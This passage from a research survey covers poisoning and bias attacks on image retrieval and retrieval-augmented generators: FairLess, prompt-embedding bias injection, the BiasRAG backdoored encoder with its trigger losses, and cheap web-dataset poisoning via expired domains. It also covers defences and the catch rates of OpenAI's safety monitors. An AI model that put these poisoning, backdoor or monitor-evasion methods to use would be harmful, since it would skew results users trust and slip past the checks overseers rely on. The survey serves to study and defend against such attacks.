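An attacker who could add the tokens to other people's prompts, as JOB also requires, could favour a picture already in the database without planting anything. It is uncertain whether this would work on an image generator. In the text-to-image tests, the tokens followed a caption of the chosen picture, so the prompt and the reference agreed. If the tokens followed a request for something else, such as a jeep, the prompt and the reference would conflict, as in the JOB experiments. The question-answering test shows that the tokens can retrieve a picture after unrelated text, but the model in that test had instructions to describe whatever it received.

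The owners' method could affect other users more easily, because it needs no optimisation and no access to the encoder. The keys are harmless only because nobody else types them; none of more than 10,000 ordinary questions retrieved an AQUA picture. An advertiser could instead plant pictures that display a phrase customers type, such as the name of a new product. Genuine pictures that match the phrase could be retrieved instead of the planted ones, so the method would probably work best before many genuine ones exist.

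## Attacks that skew the gender and race of retrieved people

Image search is often skewed even without an attacker. Lazzaro, Cinà and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness in vision-language text-to-image retrieval*, cite a finding by Wang, Liu and Wang (2021) that CLIP returned an average of 6.4 male images in the top ten for queries that don't mention gender. They present FairLess, an attack that worsens such skew by adding a few altered pictures to the database. The added pictures match the request except for the gender or skin tone of the person shown.

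### Two measures of skew

Bias@K compares the numbers of men and women among the top $K$ results. If query $q$ returns $n_m(q)$ pictures of men and $n_w(q)$ of women, then over a set of queries $Q$

$$\text{Bias@}K=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{n_m(q)-n_w(q)}{n_m(q)+n_w(q)}$$

Bias@10 is 1 if every person is a man, −1 if every person is a woman and 0 if there are as many men as women. A top ten with seven men and three women has a Bias@10 of $(7-3)/10=0.4$. An average of 6.4 men corresponds to 0.28 if the other pictures all show women.

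Skew@K compares a group's share of the results, $p_g$, with a target share $p_g^*$ that the researcher chooses:

$$\text{Skew}_g\text{@}K=\ln\frac{p_g}{p_g^*}$$

With a target of 50%, the same top ten has a skew of $\ln(0.7/0.5)\approx0.34$ for men and $\ln(0.3/0.5)\approx-0.51$ for women. Lazzaro and colleagues describe a version of the metric that takes the largest absolute value, here 0.51. A version that takes the largest signed value would give 0.34, so results from different papers are comparable only if they use the same version.

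Neither measure is very informative for a single query. Ten tosses of a fair coin come up heads seven or more times in 17% of cases, so seven men in one query's top ten results could easily be chance. Averages can also hide a skew. A system that returns only men for "a doctor" and only women for "a nurse" has an average Bias@K of zero over the two queries.

### Skew from the encoder and skew from the database

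The figure of 6.4 men in ten doesn't show whether the encoder or the database is responsible. Lazzaro and colleagues worked with 10,923 MSCOCO pictures labeled male or female, and 71% of them show men, so picking at random would give about seven men in ten.

To separate the two causes, the researchers built databases with fixed proportions of each group. They also needed to assign each query to a group. Captions such as "a person cooking" don't mention one, so they gave each query the label of the photograph it originally described. They call these attribute-labelled queries. If "a person cooking" comes from a photograph of a woman, it counts as a female query, and the researchers can check whether the system finds that photograph and whether the other results also show women.

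The table gives the difference between groups, in percentage points, in the share of the top five retrieved pictures that match the query's label. The first row is a calculated baseline for a retriever that ignores gender and skin tone. In a database with 30% men, it would match 30% of the time on male queries and 70% on female ones, a gap of 40 points.

| Retriever | 30% men | 50% men | 70% men | 30% dark-skinned | 50% dark-skinned | 70% dark-skinned |
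|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the attribute | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| CLIP | 23.6 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 27.6 | 2.7 | 33.9 |
| CLIP-DEB (debiased) | 31.6 | 10.6 | 11.6 | 27.4 | 3.8 | 34.8 |
| BLIP-2 | 17.1 | 2.0 | 11.6 | 26.0 | 4.0 | 32.8 |

CLIP-DEB is CLIP fine-tuned to reduce bias, with separate models for gender and race. BLIP-2 is a newer and more accurate retriever. In the unequal databases, the gap always favours the larger group, and for CLIP and BLIP-2 it is much bigger than in the balanced ones. CLIP-DEB's gender gap favours female queries by 10.6 points when the database is 50% men, and male queries by 11.6 points when it is 70% men. The make-up of the database therefore has a larger effect on who appears than the choice of encoder. For CLIP and BLIP-2, the race gaps in the unequal databases are closer to 40 points than the gender gaps are, probably because the gender captions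 often mention the person's gender, while captions seldom mention skin tone.

The encoder affects accuracy. In the balanced race database, CLIP ranked the correct photo first 10.1 percentage points more often when the photo showed a light-skinned person.

An attacker could exploit the effect of the database's makeup by uploading unaltered pictures, but it would take many of them. Raising the share of men in a balanced database of 3,000 pictures to 70% would require adding 2,000 pictures of men. FairLess needs far fewer because it targets particular requests.

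### How FairLess works

The attacker has white-box access to the retriever, can add pictures to the database, and has a collection of pictures labeled by gender or race. They choose a target query, such as "a female soccer player", and a group to promote, such as men. The attack has two steps.

The attacker first searches their own collection with the target query and keeps only pictures of the chosen group. The best matches are photographs of male footballers, which are already relevant to the query except for the person's gender.

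The attacker then collects a set $Q$ of paraphrases of the target query and changes each selected picture $x$ by a small amount $\delta$ to solve

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\;\sum_{q\in Q}\phi\big(f(x+\delta),\,g(q)\big)$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are the image and text encoders, and $\phi$ is the similarity score, usually cosine similarity. The attack runs the same optimisation that produces a hub, but on queries that all describe one scene. It needs no trigger, because users activate it by asking for the scene in their own words.

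In the main tests, the attacker could change each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255, a quarter of the limit in the hub experiments, and ran 100 rounds of optimisation. Lazzaro and colleagues also tried a much stricter limit of 0.05 on the total change, measured as the length of $\delta$ when colour values run from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, this is about a thirtieth of one step per colour value. An ordinary image file stores only whole steps, so saving the picture would probably erase most of the change. The stricter test is useful for comparing how easily the attack works on different groups, but it is weak evidence of what a real attacker could achieve.

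MSCOCO has several captions for each photograph, written by different people. In each test, one caption was the attacker's target query, another was the user's query, which the attacker never saw, and up to three more served as paraphrases. The attacker planted one or five pictures per target query, all showing the opposite group from the correct photograph.

### Results on CLIP, debiased CLIP and BLIP-2

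The gender databases held 3,000 pictures and the race databases 975. Each of three runs used 500 queries, half from each group. The table shows how often one planted picture reached the top of a balanced database under the 4-step limit. FairCLIP is another debiased version of CLIP, again with separate models for gender and race.

| Retriever | Gender, ranked first | Gender, in top five | Race, ranked first | Race, in top five |
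|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 99.2% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| CLIP-DEB | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| FairCLIP | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| BLIP-2, cosine similarity | 77.1% | 92.9% | 81.6% | 96.0% |
| BLIP-2, matching score | 14.7% | 73.0% | 17.8% | 85.8% |

Debiasing gave no protection at this limit. It changes how the encoder treats gender or skin tone, but the attacker can still compute gradients through the new encoder and optimise against it. With the stricter limit, debiasing had mixed results. FairCLIP was the hardest CLIP model to attack on gender, with the planted picture coming first for 28.2% of queries, compared with 43.1% for ordinary CLIP. But it was the easiest to attack on race, where the planted picture came first for 66.0% of queries, compared with 54.4% for ordinary CLIP.

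BLIP-2 can also rank pictures by a matching score, which estimates whether a picture and a text belong together. Lazzaro and colleagues optimised the pictures for cosine similarity and then ranked them by the matching score, to imitate an attacker who knows the model but not the scoring rule. The planted picture seldom ranked first. Ha and colleagues' attack also became less effective, though to a lesser extent, when a second model re-ranked their optimised pictures.

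The top-five figures are harder to interpret because each planted picture in these tests was an altered copy of a database picture that was already a good match. An unaltered copy would often have reached the top five too, especially in the race tests, where the captions rarely rule out either group, but the paper doesn't report how often. The first-place results for CLIP don't have this problem. CLIP ranked the correct photograph first for 29.2% of gender queries before the attack and for almost none afterwards, so the pixel changes must have had a large effect.

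Paraphrases made little difference at the 4-step limit. When the attacker optimised against the target caption alone, the planted picture came first for 94.0% of the users' differently worded gender queries. Ten paraphrases from Gemma 3, a small language model, raised this to 95.2%, and the other human captions raised it to 99.2%. Using the human captions favours the attacker, because they describe the same photograph as the user's caption. About 95% is therefore a better estimate of the success rate for an attacker who has to guess the wording, though only for small databases and a known encoder.

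### Five planted pictures

A single planted picture leaves most of the top five unchanged. With CLIP and the balanced gender database, the correct photograph was still among the top five for 49.2% of queries, down from 52.9%. With five planted pictures, it remained there for only 0.1% of gender queries and 0.3% of race queries.

For this test, Lazzaro and colleagues count the attack as successful whenever the correct photograph is missing from the top five, so the success rate can look high even when the attack does little. With the stricter limit, the attack succeeded on 59.7% of gender queries, but CLIP missed the photograph on 47.1% of gender queries without any attack, so the planted pictures account for only about 13 percentage points.

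The groups do differ under the stricter limit. With one planted picture in the balanced race database, the attack on CLIP reached first place 16.7 percentage points more often in queries for dark-skinned people than in queries for light-skinned people. Given the overall rate of 54.4%, the rates for the two groups were about 63% and 46%. Before the attack, top-five accuracy was already 7.2 points higher for light-skinned people, and five planted pictures widened that gap to 18.5 points. CLIP was already less reliable at finding dark-skinned people, so the planted pictures could outrank the genuine matches more easily.

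### When the fairness gap falls to zero

At the 4-step limit, the first-place gaps between groups almost disappeared because the attacker always promoted the opposite group. Queries about women returned men and vice versa, so both groups had a match rate near zero. The small gaps therefore don't show that retrieval became fairer. Bias@K would also average to zero, with half of the queries at 1 and half at −1.

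A real attacker would more likely skew results toward a single group. If every query returned only men, male queries would match 100% of the time and female queries 0%, a gap of 100 points. The FairLess experiments show that an attacker can choose which group appears for a given request, and skewing results toward one group would only require repeating this across many requests. But the experiments don't measure the overall skew this would produce.

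Many of the gender captions name the person's gender, so a user who asked for a woman would notice that the planted picture shows a man. This differs from a hidden skew, such as "a doctor" bringing back mostly men. The race tests are closer to a hidden skew, because a caption that doesn't mention skin tone fits the planted picture as well as the correct one.

Methods for balancing search results may not help against these attacks. Lazzaro and colleagues describe a simple method from Ali, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023) that searches separately for "a male doctor" and "a female doctor" and merges the results. It did better than several more complex methods when there was no attacker. But it reserves places based on the wording of the query rather than who is in the picture, so an attacker could optimise a photograph of a man for captions about a female doctor and take one of the places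 meant for women. Other systems guess each person's group from the picture and re-sort the results. Ghosh, Jagielski and Wilson (2022) altered pictures so that the re-sorting step could mistake the people in them for members of an under-represented group and promote them.

### How far JPEG compression helps

Lazzaro and colleagues also compressed every picture as a JPEG before encoding it. They tested this with one planted picture, the 4-step limit and balanced databases. Lower quality settings compress more strongly. The table gives the results for ordinary CLIP.

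| JPEG quality | Gender, planted picture first | Gender, correct picture first | Race, planted picture first | Race, correct picture first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 99.2% | 0.0% | 99.4% | 0.2% |
| 99 | 88.9% | 3.4% | 92.4% | 3.7% |
| 94 | 61.9% | 13.2% | 71.5% | 14.3% |
| 89 | 44.3% | 17.5% | 57.8% | 21.0% |

Even at quality 89, the planted picture came first more than twice as often as the correct one. Accuracy recovered to 17.5% for gender and 21.0% for race, compared with 29.2% and 41.4% before the attack. In the race test, the correct picture came first 12.7 percentage points more often for light-skinned queries than for dark-skinned ones, because the attack kept more of its strength against dark-skinned queries.

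Quality 89 is still mild compression, and the trend suggests that stronger settings would help more, though they would also worsen ordinary searches somewhat, which the paper doesn't measure. But compression can only remove the pixel changes, and the original picture, a relevant photograph of the wrong group, will sometimes rank first without them. An attacker who expects compression can also include it in the optimisation, as in the experiments with adversarial illusions. Lazzaro and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but leave it to future work.

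### From skewed references to skewed pictures

FairLess evaluates only retrieval. Lazzaro and colleagues warn that one planted picture could change the output of a retrieval-augmented system, but they don't connect a generator to test this.

The best reason to expect skewed retrieval to skew the generated people comes from *FairRAG* (Shrestha, Zou and colleagues, 2024), a method with the opposite aim. It retrieves photographs of people from different demographic groups and gives them to an existing image generator as references. A small added module converts each photograph into the form in which the generator normally receives text. The paper reports that the generated people were more diverse than those from earlier methods. If the balanced references caused this, references mostly from one group should make the output less diverse.

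How much more depends on how closely the generator follows its references. As a simple model, let $m_0$ be the share of men that the generator draws without references, $r$ the share of men among the references, and $w$ the influence of the references on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of men in the output is then

$$m=(1-w)\,m_0+w\,r$$

In a hypothetical example, a generator draws men for 60% of "doctor" prompts without references. If the references have weight $w=0.7$, balanced references give 53% men and all-male references give 88%. If $w=0.1$, the figures are 59% and 64%, and few people would notice the attack. The number of references also matters. If the generator uses four, and one planted man joins three references that are balanced on average, the share of men among the references, $r$, rises only from 0.5 to 0.625, which gives 62% men in the output at $w=0.7$.

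The generator's own skew, $m_0$, can be large. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, cite an analysis by Nicoletti and Bass (2023) of pictures that Stable Diffusion generated for prompts about detainees. Over 80% of the pictures showed dark-skinned people, although people of colour make up less than half of the US prison population. An attacker who pushes in the same direction as such a skew has less room to increase it.

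Some systems may have a high $w$, since Zhang and colleagues found that SDXL with IP-Adapter closely copied the composition and colours of its reference. They didn't check whether it kept a person's gender or skin tone. *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2023) notes that bias in embeddings does not always carry over into the tasks that use them, so a skewed top ten does not by itself show that the generated pictures are skewed.

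The wording of the prompt probably matters too. If the prompt is "a female soccer player" and the reference image shows a man, the generator may follow the prompt, as it often did in the JOB experiments. "A doctor giving a lecture" doesn't specify gender, so it doesn't conflict with an image of a man.

Like the clean-label attack on question answering, a FairLess picture might backfire if the generator receives only embeddings. A photograph of a man optimised for captions about a female footballer could lead such a generator to draw a woman. This problem wouldn't arise for queries that don't mention gender.

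None of the studies described here poisons an image database and then tallies the people in the generated pictures by gender or skin tone. A researcher could run the same neutral prompts with all-male, balanced and all-female references to estimate $w$, then repeat them with FairLess pictures in the database. Comparing the two sets of results would show how much of the skew remains after the pixel changes.

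### Changing the prompt's embedding instead

Huang and colleagues skew generated images without using retrieval. Their attack changes the prompt's embedding after the text encoder produces it and before the generator receives it. The attacker must therefore be able to modify the system, and could be, for example, an insider, a company that sells access to a generator, or someone who shares an altered model online.

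The attacker asks GPT-4 for 200 neutral prompts about people and a negative version of each, made only by adding adjectives. A sentence about friends having a picnic might gain "noisy", "unruly" and "chaotic". If $n_i$ is a neutral prompt, $b_i$ its negative version and $g$ the generator's text encoder, the attacker computes the average difference

$$d=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(g(b_i)-g(n_i)\big)$$

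and adds $d$ to the embedding of every prompt that users submit. In the full method, a small network first strengthens or weakens parts of $d$ to suit the prompt, so that the picture changes less.

Huang and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 1,000 neutral captions. They used LLaVA, a vision-language model, to judge whether each picture was more negative than its original version. Adding the fixed vector raised the share judged more negative from 14.4% to 82.2%. The full method reached 80.2% but kept the pictures closer to the originals.

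The two pictures in the comparison behind the 14.4% had a perfect similarity score, so the figure is apparently how often LLaVA wrongly called one of two identical copies more negative, not a natural rate of negative images. LLaVA was even less reliable with pictures from SDXL, calling one of two identical copies more positive 46.9% of the time. The attack was also weaker on SDXL, where LLaVA judged only 35.1% of the altered pictures more negative.

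A study with 24 people is more convincing. Shown an original and an altered picture, they judged the altered one more negative in 67.3% of cases and the original in 8.9%, and were unsure about the rest. But they could not reliably tell which picture had been tampered with, choosing the altered one 35.8% of the time and the original 35.7%.

These measurements, including the rise to 82.2%, are of emotional tone. Huang and colleagues show a few sample pictures with a gender bias, but they don't measure how well the method would skew gender. That could be tested by counting men and women, which would be simpler than judging mood.

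A similar vector could also skew a retriever. If the system adds a vector $d$ to the query's embedding $e_q$ before ranking pictures by dot product, picture $i$ receives the score

$$(e_q+d)\cdot e_i=e_q\cdot e_i+d\cdot e_i$$

The second term adds the same amount to a picture's score for every query. If $d$ points from pictures of women towards pictures of men, every search favours pictures of men, and the attacker doesn't need to add any pictures to the database. Rescaling to length 1 doesn't change this ranking, because it divides all the scores for one query by the same number. Huang and colleagues don't test this on a retriever.

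### Bias attacks on text retrieval

*Your RAG is Unfair* (Bagwe, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025) presents BiasRAG, an attack designed for language models that does tamper with the retriever. The attacker publishes a backdoored text encoder for others to download, as in BadRDM, and later plants documents in the victim's database.

The backdoor works only when a query contains the trigger and also concerns a chosen group, such as the followers of one religion. Training combines three losses:

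$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_T+\lambda_{G'}\mathcal{L}_{G'}+\lambda_C\mathcal{L}_C$$

The first, $\mathcal{L}_T$, moves queries that are about the chosen group and contain the trigger towards words that express a stereotype. It has nearly the same form as BadRDM's poisoning loss, with those words in place of the target pictures. The second, $\mathcal{L}_{G'}$, keeps queries about other groups close to the correct documents even when they contain the trigger. The third, $\mathcal{L}_C$, keeps queries about the chosen group close to the correct documents when they don't contain the trigger, and moves them away from the stereotype. The weights $\lambda_{G'}$ and $\lambda_C$ lie between 0 and 1. Only the query encoder changes, so the stored documents keep their embeddings.

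This design is meant to pass a fairness test that compares answers about different groups, since the tester doesn't know the trigger. FairLess has no trigger, so an operator who searches for the affected scenes will see the planted pictures, although a large database leaves many scenes to check. An image version of BiasRAG could move "a doctor" plus a trigger towards pictures of male doctors. This would combine the precision of FairLess with the concealment of a backdoor, but the victim would have to install the attacker's encoder.

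BRRA (Bias Retrieval and Reward Attack), another 2025 attack on text systems, uses planted documents to steer the language model towards biased answers. A reader can sometimes recognise a stereotype in a single written answer, but a skew in generated people is visible only across many pictures.

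## Exposure of deployed image generators, and defences

Researchers tested almost all of these attacks on systems they built themselves, with databases whose contents they knew. At least one large company now sells an image generator that looks up pictures on the open web, so it matters whether the attacks also work on commercial systems.

### Which products retrieve pictures

According to Google's *Nano Banana image generation*, developers can turn on Google Image Search for two Gemini image models, Nano Banana 2 and Nano Banana 2.1, so that the generator uses web images as visual context. Earlier in 2026, Google offered this only on Nano Banana 2. The ordinary web search tool, which also works with Nano Banana Pro, doesn't pass images to the generator.

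It is unclear how many people image search reaches. Google's launch announcement, *Nano Banana 2*, lists it among the model's strengths and announces the model's arrival in the Gemini app. But The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that image search worked only through the developer API.

Google's specification for Nano Banana 2, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, lists file search as unsupported, but a developer can still build a search of a private picture library and pass the results to the generator as references. Nano Banana 2.1 accepts up to 14 reference images (ten of objects and four of characters). Google also offers an encoder, gemini-embedding-2, which Zhang and colleagues cite as an example of commercial access to embeddings. A product built from these parts would closely resemble the laboratory systems, and would share their weaknesses if outsiders could add pictures to the library.

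OpenAI discloses less. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that can use live web search data, but doesn't specify whether the data include pictures or only text, such as facts for an infographic. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 thinks before it generates*, only paying subscribers get extended outputs with thinking. OpenAI released Images 2.5 in September 2026. Its *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) mentions only reference photos that users supply, and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* doesn't mention web search. These documents therefore don't establish that OpenAI's generators retrieve pictures.

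None of the studies described here attacked Google's image search. The closest is the JOB experiment with DALL·E 3, which used captions from the researchers' own poisoned database.

### How Google's search differs from the laboratory systems

Google's guide explains how to turn on image search and credit the sources, but gives little information about how the search ranks pictures. One version of the API returns the search queries the model wrote. For each retrieved picture, Google also supplies the URLs of the image file and the web page it came from, and developers must link to that page.

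| | Laboratory systems | Google's image search | Tested against an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index size | 975 to 20 million pictures | Not stated | Up to 20 million with a backdoored retriever, about 480,000 with planted items alone |
| Ranking | Usually similarity from one known encoder | Not stated | No |
| Query | Usually the user's own words | Written by the model | Only with reworded questions |
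| Second model re-sorts results | Seldom | Not stated | Yes, in small databases |
| Retrieved references | 1 to 32 | Number not stated | Yes |

A planted picture competes with more pictures in a larger index. If the similarities between a query and unrelated pictures follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest of $n$ scores lies roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$ above the average. Going from 3,000 pictures to 3 billion raises this from $4.0\sigma$ to $6.6\sigma$. With an illustrative $\sigma$ of 0.04, the highest competing score rises by about 0.10.

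That would be enough to stop a typical universal hub, since hubs beat the true pictures by only 0.08 on average in the ImageBind tests. An adversarial illusion optimised for a single query can score 0.96 and would still come first. This estimate is rough because real scores may not follow a bell curve. It suggests, though, that a larger index protects much better against universal hubs than against pictures aimed at one request.

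The unknown ranking rule is probably a bigger obstacle for an attacker. Hubs hardly transferred between unrelated encoders, so pixel changes tuned to CLIP may have no effect on Google's ranking. If the ranking also depends on the text around a picture, an attacker could falsify that text instead, as Edemacu and Shokri did with captions. No experiment described here tests either possibility on a web search engine.

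Query rewriting could stop attacks that add words to the prompt. JOB's phrases and ImageAuditor's tokens work only if they reach the retriever, and a language model that turns a long prompt into a short search query may drop them. No published work has tested either attack against such a model.

For planted pictures, query rewriting could even help the attacker. Users might ask for a quetzal in hundreds of different ways, but the model may turn most of these requests into "resplendent quetzal", which gives the attacker a single text to target. The attacker can also send their own requests and read the queries and picture addresses in the responses to see whether their picture was among the results. In the experiments with reworded questions, rewording did little to protect against planted items, which fits this view.

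### How an outsider can place a picture

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed that an outsider can cheaply replace pictures in a web collection. Many such collections are lists of web addresses from which each user downloads the pictures. If a website's owner lets the domain name expire, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million pictures.

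That share is about 40,000 pictures, while most of the poisoning attacks described here need between one and five pictures per target. The attacker can't choose the captions attached to the purchased addresses, but captions don't affect a retriever that compares the prompt only with pictures.

Some operators could be vulnerable to a simpler version of the attack. If an operator stores old embeddings but fetches each picture from its original address when needed, an attacker can buy the address of a picture that already ranks highly and replace the picture with anything. The old embedding still determines the rank, so the new picture needs no optimisation. Nobody appears to have tested this on an image generator. Operators could prevent it by fetching and encoding the pictures at the same time.

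Carlini and colleagues also described attacks on datasets built from regular snapshots of sites such as Wikipedia. An attacker who knows the schedule can make an edit just before a snapshot is taken. The edit stays in the snapshot even if moderators remove it from the site minutes later.

An attacker targeting a live search engine has to publish a picture and get it to rank, because there is no fixed list of addresses to buy. Ranking is likely to be hard for "banana" and easier for a subject with few pictures online. Google's examples of image search are fairly specialised, such as the resplendent quetzal and the Timareta butterfly, and The Decoder mentions a church in the French town of Voiron.

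### Checking where pictures come from

The usual remedy for swapped pictures is to publish a cryptographic hash with each address and reject any file that no longer matches. The check takes little computation, and an attacker who knows about it still can't produce a different file with the same hash. However, it also rejects pictures that a website has only resized or recompressed. It doesn't help against a picture that was malicious when the operator first listed it, as in most of the poisoning attacks described here.

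Operators could also look for marks of AI generation. Nano Banana puts an invisible watermark called SynthID in every image. OpenAI also uses SynthID, along with C2PA metadata, which record an image's origin. Rejecting marked images would catch careless attackers who planted the output of these services. It would miss FairLess's altered photographs and the Stable Diffusion v1.5 images from the BadRDM and JOB experiments. It would also remove harmless generated images, which some operators want in their databases.

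A limit on how many results can come from one source may be more useful, though none of the attack papers tests it. In the Poisoned-MRAG experiments, five planted pairs usually filled all three retrieval slots. With at most one result per website, the attacker would need three sites that look unrelated to do the same. The limit has little downside, but it wouldn't help a generator that uses only one reference, and an attacker who expected it could buy more domains.

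Source records are also useful after an attack. If a user reports a strange image, a developer using Google's search can look up the pages that supplied the references and block those pages. The operator of a system that keeps only embeddings can't do this unless they also store the source of each one.

### Comparing and hardening the encoder

Comparing the encoder with a trusted copy, as described earlier, takes few resources and can defend against backdoored retrievers such as BadRDM's. An attacker who knows about the check can do little to avoid it, because the backdoor works only by changing what the encoder retrieves. A subtler backdoor might still go undetected. If both encoders retrieve doctors but one retrieves mostly men, the operator could mistake the difference for the effect of legitimate fine-tuning. The comparison can't detect planted pictures, since the trusted encoder would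 retrieve them too. No published work has tested it against BadRDM, with or without an informed attacker.

Planted pictures with altered pixels call for an encoder that small changes can't mislead. FARE, a method from 2024, fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder for this purpose. With $f$ for the original encoder and $f'$ for the hardened one, it solves

$$\min_{f'}\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|f(x_i)-f'(x_i+\delta)\big\|_2^2$$

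The inner part searches for the change to picture $x_i$ that moves its embedding furthest. The outer part trains the encoder to give the altered picture the same embedding as the original. Because unaltered pictures keep nearly the same embeddings, an operator can swap in the new encoder without retraining the generator. An older method, TeCoA, trains on category labels instead and works less well on other tasks.

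For embeddings of length 1, the distance that FARE reduces also limits how far an attacker can raise a picture's score. For any query $q$ and text encoder $g$,

$$\big|\cos(f'(x+\delta),g(q))-\cos(f(x),g(q))\big|\le\big\|f'(x+\delta)-f(x)\big\|$$

In the earlier example with invented scores, the advertisement for trainers started at 0.02 and had to outscore a photograph of a bicycle at 0.31, so the attacker would have to move the advertisement's embedding by at least 0.29. A FairLess photograph starts much closer. If it scores 0.28 and the best genuine match scores 0.30, a move of just over 0.02 is enough. A robust encoder should therefore help more against irrelevant pictures than against pictures that already fit the request.

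*Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to the text encoder. Its method, LEAF, trains the encoder to give a caption the same embedding when one of its characters changes. During training, LEAF tries a space at each of 50 random positions and keeps the position that moves the embedding most. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the most damaging one.

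This shortcut makes the training practical. On a small CLIP model, finding the changes for 128 captions took 3.23 seconds, compared with 118 seconds for a more thorough search. The full training goes through 80,000 captions 30 times, so at these speeds the searches would take about 17 hours instead of 26 days. After one pass through the data, the encoder's accuracy under attack was almost the same, at 59.8% with the fast search and 60.2% with the thorough one.

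The training also excludes changes that create a new English word. Turning "cat" into "car" changes the meaning of the user's request, and an encoder trained to ignore the difference would confuse the two. Without this rule, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 65.5%, compared with 74.7% for the FARE model that LEAF started from.

LEAF raised accuracy on AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, from 44.5% to 63.3% when an attacker could change one character. In image–text retrieval with two characters changed, recall was on average 10 percentage points higher than with ordinary CLIP. In both tests, the attacker looked for changes that fooled the hardened encoder itself, so the results apply to an informed attacker.

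LEAF trains for changes of a character or two, but none of the retrieval attacks described here relies on edits that small. JOB adds five words and ImageAuditor adds eight tokens, which are far larger changes. LEAF may help with deliberate misspellings, but those are a different problem from poisoning.

The image side is more relevant. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained and tested their image encoders against changes of up to 2 steps out of 255. FairLess allows 4 steps, the main hub attack 16 and Poisoned-MRAG 32. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested the image encoders on classification, which doesn't establish how often a search would still return a planted picture. Running the hub attack against a FARE encoder at 2, 4 and 16 steps would be a useful and fairly easy experiment.

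### Detecting hubs when they arrive

Querybank normalisation, the defence against hubs described earlier, works poorly on new ones unless the operator keeps recalculating. The operator could instead examine each picture once, before accepting it. For every query $q$ in a bank $Q$, the system stores $s_q$, the best score of any picture already in the database. It then counts the searches that a new picture $v$ would win:

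$$N(v)=\big|\{q\in Q:\mathrm{sim}(e_q,e_v)>s_q\}\big|$$

With 25,000 queries and embeddings of 512 numbers, this takes about 13 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second.

In the ImageBind results, the strongest natural hub ranked first for 102 of 25,000 captions and one universal hub for 21,136, so a limit of 500 captions would easily separate them. A hub aimed at one cluster also ranked first for 8.6% of unrelated captions, or about 2,150, so the limit should catch it even though querybank normalisation did not. A hub for one word ranked first for only 0.2% of unrelated captions, or about 50, so it could pass if few queries in the bank contain the word.

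These calculations haven't been tested, and an attacker who knew about the count could probably avoid it. The retrieval loss of Shereen and colleagues already includes a term that lowers a page's similarity to questions outside the target set, which would also reduce $N(v)$. The count can't detect attacks aimed at a single question or scene, including FairLess, because those pictures don't need to be retrieved in many searches.

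### Re-sorting the candidates

A vision-language model can compare each candidate image with the prompt before the image reaches the generator. This should stop irrelevant images that rank highly only because of pixel changes tuned to the retrieval encoder. In the FairLess tests, changing the scoring rule alone kept most planted images out of first place.

Re-sorting the retrieved results can backfire when the planted picture looks relevant. This happened with Ha and colleagues' unoptimised pictures, which had captions written for the question.

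Re-sorting also can't help if every candidate is malicious, so the second model has to be able to reject pictures, and the generator has to work without references when all of them are rejected. ImageRAG could fall back on its first draft.

Shereen and colleagues found that an attacker who knows which model acts as judge can usually get past it, but not past other judges. An operator could choose the judge at random for each request or keep its identity secret, although an attacker who can submit many requests might still find an image that gets past every judge. Judging more candidates also takes more computation. Judging 20 takes up to 20 model runs per prompt, or one long run if the model can compare them together.

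### Checking the finished image

The last check can happen after generation. OpenAI already runs a safety check on the request, and a monitoring model checks the safety of every image that goes into or comes out of its image generation tool. If the tool does receive web images, the input check should cover them too.

OpenAI measured these checks on ChatGPT Images 2.0 with prompts written to produce forbidden images:

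| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images that broke the rules | 685 of 3,112 | 464 of 6,944 |
| Caught by the request check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |

The image check matters more for a poisoned reference, because the user's request is innocent and contains nothing for the request check to detect. With the image check alone, thinking mode would miss about 23% of the forbidden images. That figure is only a loose guide, because poisoned references might produce images that are easier or harder to recognise. OpenAI wrote the prompts to be difficult, but the card doesn't report attacks optimised against the monitor.

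The bigger limitation is that these checks look for forbidden content, so they would not flag a banana in place of a desk or an unrequested brand of trainers. To catch these errors, the system has to compare the image with the prompt. Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text* reports that the model can "verify its outputs", but does not specify what it verifies. ImageRAG already compares its first draft with the prompt, and could do the same with the final image.

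Comparing the final image with the prompt should work well against BadRDM and JOB when they replace the subject. If a user asks for a jeep and gets a black bear, the missing jeep can be detected without inspecting the retriever. The comparison wouldn't help when the prompt leaves the attacked detail open, such as the brand of a shoe. UFID, the best defence in the BadRDM tests, compares several outputs with each other and also misses attacked details that fit the request. The attack papers don't test comparing the image with the prompt, so it is unknown how easily an informed attacker could fool this check.

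A check's false alarms may matter more than the computing power it uses. OpenAI says that people create over 3 billion images a week with its tools. A check that wrongly rejected 1% of them would block over 30 million images a week.

### Why relevance checks miss a demographic skew

A relevance check gives each picture a score $r(q,v)$ for the query and accepts it if the score is high enough. Suppose a search for "a doctor giving a lecture" returns five relevant photographs, three of women and two of men. FairLess replaces the photographs of women with equally relevant photographs of men. Every picture still shows a doctor giving a lecture, so every score can stay the same. No threshold on $r$ can distinguish the two sets of results, because the check scores each picture separately and the skew appears only across the whole set.

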